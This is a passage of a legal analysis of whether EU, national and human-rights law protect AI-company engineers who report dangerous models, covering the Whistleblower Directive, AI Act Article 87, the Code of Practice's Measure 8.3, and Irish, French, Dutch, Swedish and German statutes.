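A future breach must be "very likely" to occur. The Directive does not define this phrase, but it sounds stricter than the "likely" of British law. As with Britain's legal-obligation ground, the test concerns the likelihood of the breach, not of the harm.

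If the managers are still undecided and he thinks there is a 30% chance that they will break a safety rule, he may not meet the test, because he must reasonably suspect that a breach is very likely, not just that it might happen.

Article 5(2) also covers attempts to conceal breaches, so an engineer can report a manager who deletes test results that show a violation. If the results show only a danger that is lawful, deleting them does not count as concealing a breach, unless some other listed rule requires the company to keep them. In Britain, concealing information about a danger to health or safety qualifies even if the danger is lawful.

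### What the engineer may get wrong

Article 6(1) protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They must also have used one of the permitted channels. Their motives are irrelevant, according to the preamble, but anyone who knowingly reports false information gets no protection.

Suppose the engineer reports that his company trained a model on patients' records without permission, but the records were invented and a colleague had mislabelled them as real. He can still qualify for protection if the label gave him good reason to believe his report was true.

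He can also be wrong about the law. The second part of the test allows a reasonable mistake about whether the subject is on the list. The preamble also mentions acts that the person "has reasonable grounds to consider as breaches", which suggests he can be mistaken about whether the conduct was unlawful. That would give him much the same latitude as Mr Babula had in Britain.

It is uncertain how much legal knowledge a court would expect of an engineer. In Himov, a national court asked the Court of Justice what "reasonable grounds" means, but the Court indicated that the request was manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information. According to NEIWA, people often cannot tell whether their concern falls within the scope of the Directive, which can delay or discourage reports. This confusion should make an engineer's mistake easier to excuse, but it would be harder to excuse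 if he had read clear advice from a lawyer that the rule did not apply and had no reason to doubt that advice.

Some authorities want a stricter test. One proposal in NEIWA's survey of its members would protect only reports that the receiving body considers sufficiently substantiated. Protection would then depend partly on an official's opinion, which the engineer cannot know in advance. Under another proposal, the EU would state clearly that countries may not add conditions to those in Article 6.

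An engineer who writes in his memo that the release is "perfectly legal but reckless" will also struggle to show that he believed he was reporting a breach. The London engineer could write the same sentence without weakening his case on the health or safety ground.

### Dangers outside the list

The AI Office's reporting channel could mislead people about what counts as a breach. The channel opened in November 2025, and the AI Office, as quoted by AIWI, welcomed information about AI Act violations and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An engineer might reasonably take that as an invitation to report activity that is dangerous but legal. The AI Office may want to hear about it, but its invitation does not change the definition of a breach.

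EU law separately protects workers who raise dangers in the workplace. The preamble to the Directive mentions a 1989 law under which employers must not put workers at a disadvantage for asking them to deal with hazards. That law concerns the safety of people at work, so it would help an engineer worried about a faulty battery in the server room much more than one worried about a stranger with a biological weapon.

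The scope of the Directive may change. The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 17 December 2025 to report on the promised review. But the evaluation was still going on in late November 2026, when national experts met in Brussels to discuss a study's preliminary findings, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

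Many of the people consulted for *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the EESC, an EU advisory committee, considered the directive's present scope too narrow. NEIWA wants a minimum standard that covers serious wrongdoing, including breaches of national law and of more areas of EU law. That standard would still not cover a danger that involves no wrongdoing.

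## How the AI Act turns some AI dangers into breaches

The Directive does not protect a report about a lawful danger, but the EU can make a danger somebody's legal responsibility. The AI Act does this for the most capable AI models by requiring their providers (the companies that develop them and put them on the market) to look for certain large-scale risks and reduce them. An engineer who sees his company neglect that duty can report that as a breach.

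### Article 87

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Act relies on Article 87 because the Act is not listed in the Whistleblower Directive's annex. The Act amended nine other EU laws, including a directive on collective consumer claims, but not the Whistleblower Directive. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that simplified and delayed parts of the AI Act, did not amend the Directive either. It amended only the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation safety and machinery.

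The missing entry shouldn't matter in principle, because an EU regulation can extend an earlier directive without amending its text. But Article 87 covers "infringements", which may be narrower than the Directive's "breaches". A developer that kept its training runs just below a threshold could argue that it had avoided the Act without infringing it. Article 87 probably brings in the whole Directive, including its definitions, but an engineer would still be safer citing a specific duty.

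### Does national law have to change first?

A regulation binds companies directly, but the Court of Justice has long held that a worker cannot enforce a directive against a private employer. Article 87 is hard to classify because it is part of a regulation but applies a directive.

Suppose a member state copied the Directive's annex into its whistleblower law in 2021 and has not updated the list since. In October 2026, an engineer there reports an infringement of the AI Act, and his company dismisses him. His lawyer would argue that Article 87 binds everyone, so the protection in national law now extends to his report. The company would reply that the Directive requires member states to prohibit retaliation, so applying it to the AI Act only requires the government to extend its law.

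The engineer has a reasonable case, because national courts must interpret national law consistently with EU law as far as the national wording allows. A judge has room to include the AI Act if the statute refers to the Directive's scope in general terms, but much less if it gives a closed list of laws. If the judge can't read the statute to cover the Act, the engineer may have to seek compensation from the state for failing to legislate, which is a poor substitute for a claim against the company that dismissed him.

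Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might miss the August 2026 date. A worker should therefore check whether national law already covers the AI Act before relying on Article 87.

An EU statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* extends protection to "reports concerning infringements of the AI Act from 2 August 2026". The date could apply to the report or to the infringement. Article 87 covers "the reporting of infringements", so the date should apply to the report. An engineer who reports now that his company skipped required tests in March 2026 should therefore be protected, provided the duty to test already applied to the model in March.

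### What the omnibus delayed

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 87 took effect. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to Article 87 or the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that the omnibus did not affect the August 2026 start of enforcement.

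| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models released on or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Protection for people who report infringements of the AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
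| Duties on general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Main duties on high-risk systems for uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main duties on high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

These dates matter to a whistleblower because nobody can breach a duty before it applies. A worker who reports in December 2026 that a recruitment tool fails the high-risk rules is reporting a future breach at most. He must reasonably suspect that the company is very likely to break the rules once they apply a year later.

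The same problem affects older general-purpose models. A company that released a model in the spring of 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so an engineer who reports today that nobody has assessed the model's risks may not be reporting a current breach. This should affect fewer frontier cases over time, since companies replace their best models quickly.

### From a dangerous model to a breach

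To report the danger in his memo as a breach of the AI Act, the EU engineer needs to show that his company had a duty to deal with it and may have failed to do so.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would pass this threshold in about 29 days.

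The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops, and that a provider can argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite exceeding it. The provider must notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. An engineer who knows that his company has hidden a large training run could report the concealment alone, even if the model is safe.

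Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the products and services that other companies build on the model. Finally, it must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents as examples, so a model that helps people make biological weapons is well within the definition.

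Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level" that may come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
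- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity

A breach is easier to identify if the company never carried out adversarial testing, or concealed a serious incident from the AI Office, than if its filters are weak. Article 55 does not set a maximum level of risk. The engineer's managers will say that the filters are the mitigation, that they considered his memo, and that the remaining risk is small, and the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether the company has done enough.

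To be protected, he needs a reasonable suspicion that the company has failed to mitigate the risk, but he doesn't have to prove it. If testers got past the filters in an afternoon and the company released the model without strengthening them, his suspicion looks reasonable. It would look weaker if the company had strengthened the filters twice and he simply thought a third round was necessary.

The AI Act may also handle small chances of catastrophe better than British law does. The London engineer can't be sure that a 2% chance of mass casualties makes danger "likely". Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, and the definition of these risks covers harmful effects that are reasonably foreseeable, even if they aren't probable. The EU engineer's 2% estimate is therefore good evidence that the company had such a risk to address.

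### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and general. The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter explains in more detail how a provider can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign.

The chapter requires signatories to assess and manage the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and generally requires independent outside evaluators for new frontier models. It also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, replacing "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious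 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to health or property.

An engineer can check events against these details. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and three weeks later nobody has told the AI Office. An engineer who knows the five-day deadline has good reason to suspect a breach of Article 55.

Even so, breaking the Code isn't automatically an infringement of the AI Act. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and those who don't must show that they comply by other adequate means. A signatory that ignores part of the Code therefore loses an easy way of proving its compliance, but could still argue that it met the duty another way. The Code can also matter to a company that never signed it. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines suggesting that non-signatories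 compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps.

The omnibus also slightly changed the Code's legal position in 2026. The original AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. Under the replacement provision, the Commission assesses whether codes are adequate and publishes the result, so the Code's commitments are less likely to become binding on everyone.

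### Measure 8.3 protects reports of risk

One of those promises nearly removes the difference between danger and breach. Measure 8.3 of the Code concerns a company's "risk culture". Its seventh item is "not retaliating in any form" against a person for "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities "about systemic risks stemming from their models". The person must have learned the information through work for the signatory and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

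The item does not mention a breach. On its wording, the engineer could tell a competent authority that his company had complied with every rule and still released a model that might help someone kill thousands of people. The company would have promised not to punish him for this with dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations or a hostile working environment. The promise applies to "any person" and has no geographical limit, so it seems to cover a signatory's London staff and contractors.

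The Code's ban on reprisals is narrower than either law in one respect, because it covers only information that a person gives to competent authorities. It therefore does not cover the memo to his managers. Other parts of the Code deal with internal warnings. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk and must maintain channels for raising concerns. But the list of forbidden reprisals belongs to the item on reports to authorities.

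It is unclear whether that item also covers disclosures to the press. "Publishing" usually means making something public, and it would be odd to publish information "to competent authorities". A journalist's source could argue that those three words apply only to "providing", so any publication of information about systemic risks is protected. The company could reply that the words limit "publishing" too. Kodama and Chen summarise the promise as covering reports to authorities, which is the safer reading for a worker to rely on.

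There is also some doubt about how firm the promise is. Kodama and Chen treat it as a commitment by each signatory. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this part of the Code, describes the measure's requirement more generally, as promoting a healthy risk culture and "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk". A company could argue that not retaliating is one sign of such a culture, and that a single dismissal doesn't prove it broke the measure.

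Enforcement is the bigger weakness. Only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It could treat retaliation as evidence that a signatory isn't following the Code. But Article 55 does not mention retaliation, so the Commission would probably struggle to justify a fine for one dismissal, and a fine would not give the engineer his job back.

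The engineer has no obvious way to sue under the Code, because he is not a party to it. He might have a better chance if the company repeated the promise in its own whistleblower policy and that policy formed part of his employment contract. The sixth item of Measure 8.3 may help him, since under it, signatories tell their workers about the policy every year and make it readily available, for example on a website.

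The promise could also help an engineer indirectly under the Directive, by making it easier to excuse a mistake about the Directive's scope. A company that tells its staff every year that they may report systemic risks will find it harder to argue that he was unreasonable to think the law protected him. He would still need to have believed that he was reporting a breach.

### Dangers the Act leaves out

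Suppose a company trains a small model for biological research using a hundredth of the Act's computing threshold, and the model turns out to be good at designing dangerous viruses. Unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, Article 55 does not apply. If it counts as a general-purpose model, its provider has only the basic duties, which concern technical documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training content. A London engineer could report the danger under the health or safety ground regardless of how much computing the company had used.

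The Act also excludes AI systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model to the public therefore does not escape its duties by also selling it to an army. But if it builds a separate system only for the army, a danger in that system is unlikely to be an infringement of the Act. The Directive also excludes some defence and security matters, so a report about such a system could face both exclusions.

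The AI Act has two geographic limits that British law lacks. First, its duties on general-purpose models apply only to those placed on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If an American company sells a model only outside the EU, an engineer in its Paris office may have no breach to report, even if he thinks the model could start a pandemic that reaches France. Second, even for models sold in the EU, Article 55 covers only systemic risks "at Union level". That would include a pandemic but might not include a risk confined to elections in Brazil.

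The hardest exclusion to apply is for risks that the provider has assessed and accepted. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks, but not to eliminate them. Under the Code, a signatory should proceed with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the signatory initially makes that determination itself.

The engineer's managers might have run all the required tests, strengthened the filters, hired outside evaluators and recorded his 2% estimate, and still concluded that the true figure was nearer 0.01% and that they could accept it. He may well be right that the danger is much greater, but his report would then look like a disagreement with a decision that the Act left to the company. The London engineer's position would hardly change, because her claim depends on whether she reasonably believed in the danger. For a company that takes its duties seriously, the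 difference between the two laws probably matters most in a case like this.

Even in such a case, the EU engineer can report a defect in the assessment if the managers reached 0.01% by leaving out the worst test results, used methods that specialists had abandoned, or changed the company's definition of acceptable risk the week before release. But he needs evidence of how they made the decision, which an engineer who ran only one of the tests may never see.

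### Models that companies use only internally

In the other version of the case, the company uses the model internally without releasing it. This is realistic, since OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary that tests the arguments on both sides. Companies also use their own models to help build more capable ones. A California law, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no equally clear rule.

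The engineer's simplest argument is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. A company could hardly mitigate the risks of developing a model if its duty began only after development had finished. But this may show only that, when the Act already covers a model, the duty also applies during its development. Pistillo treats whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company as a separate question.

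The company would start with Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. (A model is the trained component, while a system combines a model with software and other parts so that people can use it.) The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

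Pistillo thinks the most persuasive reply relies on the difference between a model and a system. If the company connects its model to tools and gives it to staff in its Paris office as a coding assistant, that assistant is an AI system. The company has arguably put it into service, because Article 3(11) defines that as including supply "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, which is part of the preamble, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this argument, Article 55 applies even though no customer has used the model.

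Another argument relies on a broad meaning of "placing on the market". The Act's definition covers supplying a model free of charge for use in the course of a commercial activity, and Commission guidelines give a model used for "internal processes" as an example. Pistillo is more cautious about this argument because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

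Recital 97 also helps the company, because it excludes a provider's own model if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to third parties, and if people's rights are not affected. A tool that summarises the minutes of staff meetings probably qualifies. The exception is much less likely to cover a model that writes most of the code for the company's next product. The exception also suggests that the legislators expected the Act to cover some internal uses, since otherwise they would not have needed a conditional exception.

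The company could instead rely on Article 2(6), which excludes AI that a developer builds and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly and borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on products and production processes. A deliberately flawed model that researchers train in order to study deception would fit the exclusion. A model that helps the company train its next commercial product probably would not, because it also serves a commercial purpose.

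The Code supports the engineer's case if his company has signed it. Its glossary defines use of a model to include use by the signatory, and it commits signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. Kwon and Casper (2026), who count unclear scope as one of three gaps in recent AI laws, think the Code settles whether signatories' internal models face oversight. That may go too far, since a voluntary code can't extend the Act, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue that its own use of a model doesn't count.

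The engineer has the better argument when a company gives employees in the EU a capable model for everyday commercial work. His argument is weaker if the model is still in testing, and weaker still if it runs only in California and nobody in the EU uses it or its output. Uncertainty about the Act's scope helps him, because a reasonable mistake about it does not remove his protection. He could point to the Commission's own example of internal use, and a court might find his belief reasonable even if it eventually decided that the Act did not cover the model.

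## EU countries that protect more than the Directive requires

Article 2(2) of the Directive lets member states protect reports on subjects outside the Directive's list. Suppose the EU engineer's company ran every test that the AI Act requires, recorded his objections, accepted the remaining risk and released the model, but he still thinks it could help someone build a biological weapon. The Directive probably doesn't protect him if he reports that danger, but national law may.

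Employees in the EU can generally rely on the protective rules of the country where they usually work, even if their contract specifies another country's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. Google has its European headquarters in Dublin and a DeepMind research team in Paris, where the developer Mistral is also based. Irish, French and German law therefore matter most for frontier AI, although a salesperson in Dublin is less likely to see alarming test results than a researcher in Paris.

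| Country | Does its law cover a lawful danger? | Does it name the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Yes, if someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered | Not by May 2026, but breaches of any legal obligation count |
| France | Yes, as a threat to the general interest | It has no need to, because breaches of any EU law count |
| Netherlands | Yes, but perhaps only if somebody acted improperly | Not in the 2023 text, but serious breaches of other legal rules count |
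| Sweden | Probably, if there is a public interest in the information | It has no need to, because the general wording is broad enough |
| Germany | No | Yes, since 29 July 2026 |

### Ireland has the British ground

Ireland passed its whistleblower law five years before the EU adopted the Directive, and borrowed heavily from British law. The amended text in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) covers information tending to show that anyone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Section 43B of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* uses the same words. An engineer in Dublin can therefore report a danger that breaks no law, but would face the same dispute as an engineer in London over whether a 2% chance of mass casualties makes danger "likely". British rulings such as Kraus don't bind Irish courts, so Irish courts could decide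 that question differently.

Irish law protects workers better than British law in some respects. The Irish Act has no general public interest test and excludes only personal grievances, such as a quarrel with a colleague or a complaint that concerns the worker alone. In legal proceedings, the court or tribunal must also presume that a disclosure is protected until somebody proves otherwise, whereas a worker in Britain has to prove all five parts of the British definition.

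One exclusion in the Irish Act could leave some people who test AI models unprotected. A matter doesn't count as wrongdoing if it is the function of the worker or the worker's employer to detect it and it involves no act or omission by that employer. An engineer on a developer's own safety team should still be protected, because his employer is releasing the model. But the Act might not protect an engineer at an outside testing company hired by the developer, because detecting dangers is the testing company's job and the dangerous conduct is the developer's. This engineer would be among the people best placed to give a warning. If the danger is also a breach of Union law, he could argue that the exclusion conflicts with the Directive, which contains nothing similar.

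On 1 January 2023, Ireland added a separate ground for protecting disclosures about breaches of EU law. The ground defines a breach by reference to the EU laws in the Directive's annex (legalguide.ie, *Disclosure Channels*). Ireland updated its copy of the annex for the Digital Markets Act in 2023 and for the crypto-assets regulation in 2024, according to the list of amendments in the Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014). That list runs to 8 May 2026 and has no entry for the AI Act.

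That omission should matter little to a worker in Ireland, because the Irish Act also covers a failure to comply with "any legal obligation", apart from obligations under the worker's own contract. This easily includes an infringement of the AI Act, and it applies wherever the failure happens and whichever country's law applies. The Irish ground also requires only that a future failure be "likely", while the Directive requires a future breach to be "very likely".

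### France protects warnings about the general interest

The French definition of a whistleblower is broader. *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022 visant à améliorer la protection* (Journal officiel, 2022) defines a whistleblower as a person who reports or discloses information about a crime, "a threat or harm to the general interest", or a violation of French, EU or certain international rules. Because the law lists threats separately from violations, a threat doesn't have to involve a violation. A model that could help a stranger cause mass casualties is a threat to the general interest in the ordinary sense of those words.

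France's 2016 law covered only "serious" threats and harm, according to the Assemblée nationale, and required the whistleblower to act disinterestedly. In 2022 Parliament dropped the word "serious" and replaced the requirement of disinterest with a ban on direct financial reward. An engineer therefore loses protection if he sells his story to a newspaper, but not merely because he resents his manager. He must still act in good faith, a condition that Britain no longer imposes and that is hard to reconcile with the Directive, under which motives are irrelevant.

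The French wording also suits reports of unlikely catastrophes. An internal report must concern facts that have happened or are very likely to happen in the organisation concerned. If an engineer sees a 2% chance that a model will enable an attack, and managers plan to release it on Monday, the release is the very likely fact. The law doesn't separately require the attack to be likely, because a threat can exist without being probable. The engineer may therefore have a stronger argument in France than in the UK or Ireland.

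French law covers reports of any violation of EU law, so the AI Act doesn't need to be added to a list. But it excludes information covered by certain secrecy rules, including those for national defence, medical confidentiality and lawyers' professional secrecy. A memo that quotes classified weapons research could therefore fall outside the law's protection even if the threat it describes is real.

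### The Netherlands and Sweden cover social wrongs

Dutch law protects people who report a *misstand*, which roughly means a social wrong. The current law took effect on 18 February 2023 and widened the definition of *misstand*, according to *Veilig voor de melder?* (2024), a review of how the law works from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties.

The Dutch *Wet van 25 januari 2022 tot wijziging van de Wet Huis voor* (Staatsblad, 2023) defines wrongdoing to include breaches of Union law, breaches of other legal rules, and dangers to public health or people's safety. The public interest must be at stake unless the wrongdoing is a breach of Union law. It always is at stake if the conduct affects more than personal interests and is serious, extensive or part of a pattern. Releasing a model that could kill thousands of people is certainly serious, even though it is a single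 act.

The difficulty is the phrase that ends the list of dangers, "as a result of an improper way of acting or failing to act". If it applies to every danger on the list, the engineer must have reason to think his managers behaved improperly. Managers who buried the worst test results probably did behave improperly, but he would find it harder to say so of managers who hired outside evaluators, discussed his memo for a week and reached a different conclusion.

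The phrase about improper conduct may apply only to the last item on the list, danger to the proper functioning of a public service or a company. The Huis voor klokkenluiders (2023), the Dutch whistleblower authority, lists danger to public health and danger to people's safety separately and doesn't require improper conduct for either. The grammar allows both readings, but the authority's makes more sense. A company can malfunction in many harmless ways, and the law needs some way to exclude them, whereas a serious danger to people's lives is worth reporting whatever caused it. Even on the authority's reading, the law requires an act or omission, but releasing the model is an act.

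Dutch law also covers breaches of an employer's internal rules, if the rules impose a concrete obligation and the employer made them under a legal requirement. This could help an engineer whose company ignores its own AI safety policy. The engineer would argue that the company adopted the policy to meet its duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The company would reply that Article 55 requires it to mitigate risks but doesn't require that particular form of policy.

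Dutch protection is less clear for reports about breaches of the AI Act itself. The Dutch definition of a breach of Union law refers to the subjects in Article 2 of the Directive, but the AI Act relies on its own Article 87 instead. An engineer can probably rely on the wording about other legal rules, since an EU regulation is binding law in the Netherlands. The government could remove the doubt in its law implementing the AI Act, but that law is late. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) announced in April that a draft would go to public consultation for six weeks. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, noted that the cabinet had accepted that the law would probably miss the EU's deadline.

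Sweden's 2021 law covers information about *missförhållanden* if there is a public interest in disclosing it. The word can mean a bad state of affairs as well as an illegal act, so a reckless but lawful release could qualify. As in the Netherlands, the engineer would find it harder to qualify for protection if his managers had taken great care over the decision to release.

### Germany requires a violation

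Germany's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen sowie zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) protects people who report violations (*Verstöße*), and its list of violations goes well beyond the Directive's. Section 2 covers every violation that carries a criminal penalty. It also covers violations that carry an administrative fine, if the rule protects life, limb, health or the rights of employees. Violations of many other German and EU rules are listed as well.

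The German law lets an engineer in Munich report violations of many more rules, but he still has to report a violation. If his company has complied with the AI Act and committed no other violation, the statute doesn't cover a report that its model is dangerous. The argument that releasing the model defeats the purpose of safety law is also weaker in Germany, because section 3 of the German law includes abuse in its definition of a violation, while the Directive mentions abusive practices in its preamble.

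Germany is the only one of these five countries whose whistleblower law clearly names the AI Act. The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) added "violations of provisions of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689" to that law's closed list of reportable violations. It was published on 28 July 2026 and took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 of the AI Act began to apply. Germany needed the amendment more than France or Ireland, whose laws use general wording. Without it, a German judge would have had to decide whether Article 87 could extend the list by itself.

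Under Germany's whistleblower statute, an engineer has a very clear claim if he learns that his company never carried out adversarial testing, but no claim if he learns only that its tests found something frightening.

### Late and faulty laws

Many countries transposed the Directive late. When the European Commission reported on transposition in 2024, it had five cases pending before the Court of Justice and further infringement proceedings open against six member states. In January 2024 it had also sent formal letters to two countries that missed the later deadline for medium-sized companies to set up reporting channels. The Court fined five countries in March 2025, and Germany's penalty of €34 million was by far the largest.

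Every EU country now has a whistleblower law, so for a worker who speaks up today, past delays in passing these laws matter less than mistakes in them. Koivula and Koch explain that the Commission found several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation. A worker who reports on a subject that her country's law wrongly leaves out may have no claim against a private employer, even if the Commission takes the government to court.

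Until the Commission finishes evaluating the Directive, an engineer should check their country's statute rather than assume it meets the Directive's requirements. For AI disclosures, the most useful things to check are whether the statute covers EU law in general or only listed laws and, if there is a list, when the government last updated it.

### Article 10 of the Convention

Human rights law may partly fill gaps in whistleblower law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression and binds the UK and every EU member state. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 10 to people who reveal what they learned at work.

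It set out its approach in Guja v Moldova (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press department of the Moldovan Prosecutor General's Office, gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that a leading politician had put pressure on prosecutors. He lost his job, and the Court held that his dismissal violated Article 10. It considered six factors:

- whether he had another effective way of raising the matter
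- how strong the public interest in the information was
- whether the information was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did to the employer
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

Guja worked for the state, but in Heinisch v Germany (2011) the Court applied the same factors to a nurse with an ordinary employment contract. Brigitte Heinisch worked in a Berlin elderly care home and had repeatedly told her managers that it had too few staff to look after the patients properly. Her lawyer then filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of aggravated fraud for charging for care it didn't provide. The prosecutors closed their investigation, according to a Bundestag research paper. The company dismissed her, and the German courts upheld the dismissal.

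The Strasbourg Court held that Germany had violated Article 10. Its reasoning didn't depend on the city of Berlin's majority ownership of the company, because states must protect freedom of expression in private employment too. The German courts should therefore have struck a fair balance between the employee's interests and the company's. The prosecutors had found too little evidence for a trial, but the Court did not hold this against her, since her complaint had a factual basis and she had no reason to think it false.

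Heinisch had at least alleged a crime. In Halet v Luxembourg (2023), the case about the PwC employee who leaked clients' tax documents, the Court accepted that the practices he exposed were legal. It described three kinds of information that can be in the public interest:

- unlawful acts or practices
- acts or practices that are reprehensible although they are legal
- matters that provoke a debate about whether they harm the public interest

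The public interest in disclosure is usually strongest for unlawful acts and weakest for matters that only provoke debate. The engineer could argue that releasing a model with weak filters was reprehensible, but his managers would call it a difficult judgement on which experts disagree. Even if the Court accepted the managers' description, the information could still be of public interest, and the possible loss of thousands of lives would give that interest a good deal of weight.

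Halet also gives whistleblowers more choice about whom to tell. People normally have to raise a concern with their employer or an authority before going to the press. But the Court recognised that this may be pointless when the employer's ordinary, lawful business is the problem, in which case going straight to an outside channel, and if necessary the media, may be acceptable.

In Halet, the Court also broadened the fourth factor from damage to the employer to the harmful effects of the disclosure as a whole. This could decide cases about AI. An engineer who tells the public that testers got past the filters in an afternoon embarrasses his company. If he also publishes the exact method they used, he may help the people he is worried about, and a court could reasonably hold that against him.

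### What Article 10 can do against a private company

An engineer can't sue his employer in Strasbourg, only the state, for failing to protect him, and only after losing in the national courts. This takes a long time; Halet copied the documents in 2012 and didn't win until 2023.

Article 10 is more useful as an argument in the national courts, which should interpret ordinary employment law in line with it. German law generally requires an employer to have a good reason for dismissing an established employee, except in very small businesses. The engineer in Munich could argue that an accurate, careful warning to a public authority isn't a good reason to dismiss him, even though the whistleblower statute doesn't cover it. The outcome would depend on a judge's view of all the circumstances, and he would probably have less protection if the company had denied him a promotion rather than dismissed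 him.

The London engineer can use Article 10 as well. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British tribunals must interpret legislation compatibly with the Convention as far as possible. She could therefore argue that a tribunal should accept a small chance of mass casualties as a danger under section 43B, because a warning of great public importance would go unprotected if the casualties themselves had to be probable. The argument wouldn't be enough on its own, but it would strengthen the case for the better reading of section 43B.

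### How much of the contrast survives

Irish law, like British law, can protect a warning about danger even if no law has been breached, so the two differ little on this point. French law does not require a breach either, and its wording may protect a warning about an improbable catastrophe better than Britain's does. Under Dutch and Swedish law, protection could depend on how well the managers behaved, which is irrelevant to the British health or safety ground.

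The contrast remains sharp in Germany and in any other country that protects only reports of violations. An engineer there who reports a danger that the company has lawfully accepted can rely only on Article 10 and general employment law.

The wider protection in Ireland and France is also a national choice. The Directive bars governments from using its transposition as a reason to reduce protection workers already had, but it doesn't require them to keep every later addition. If France restored the word "serious" to its definition, an engineer who warned of a danger that broke no law might have no grounds to object under the Directive, because it never required France to protect that engineer.

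## Who may receive a report, and whether they can act on it

Sections 43C to 43H of the 1996 Act set out whom a British worker may tell. Workers need to prove very little extra if they tell their own managers, and more if they tell people further removed from the company. Under the Directive, people can go straight to a public authority on almost the same terms as to their employer, but they must meet stricter conditions to go to the press.

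### Six routes in Britain

| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs besides a qualifying disclosure |
|---|---|---|
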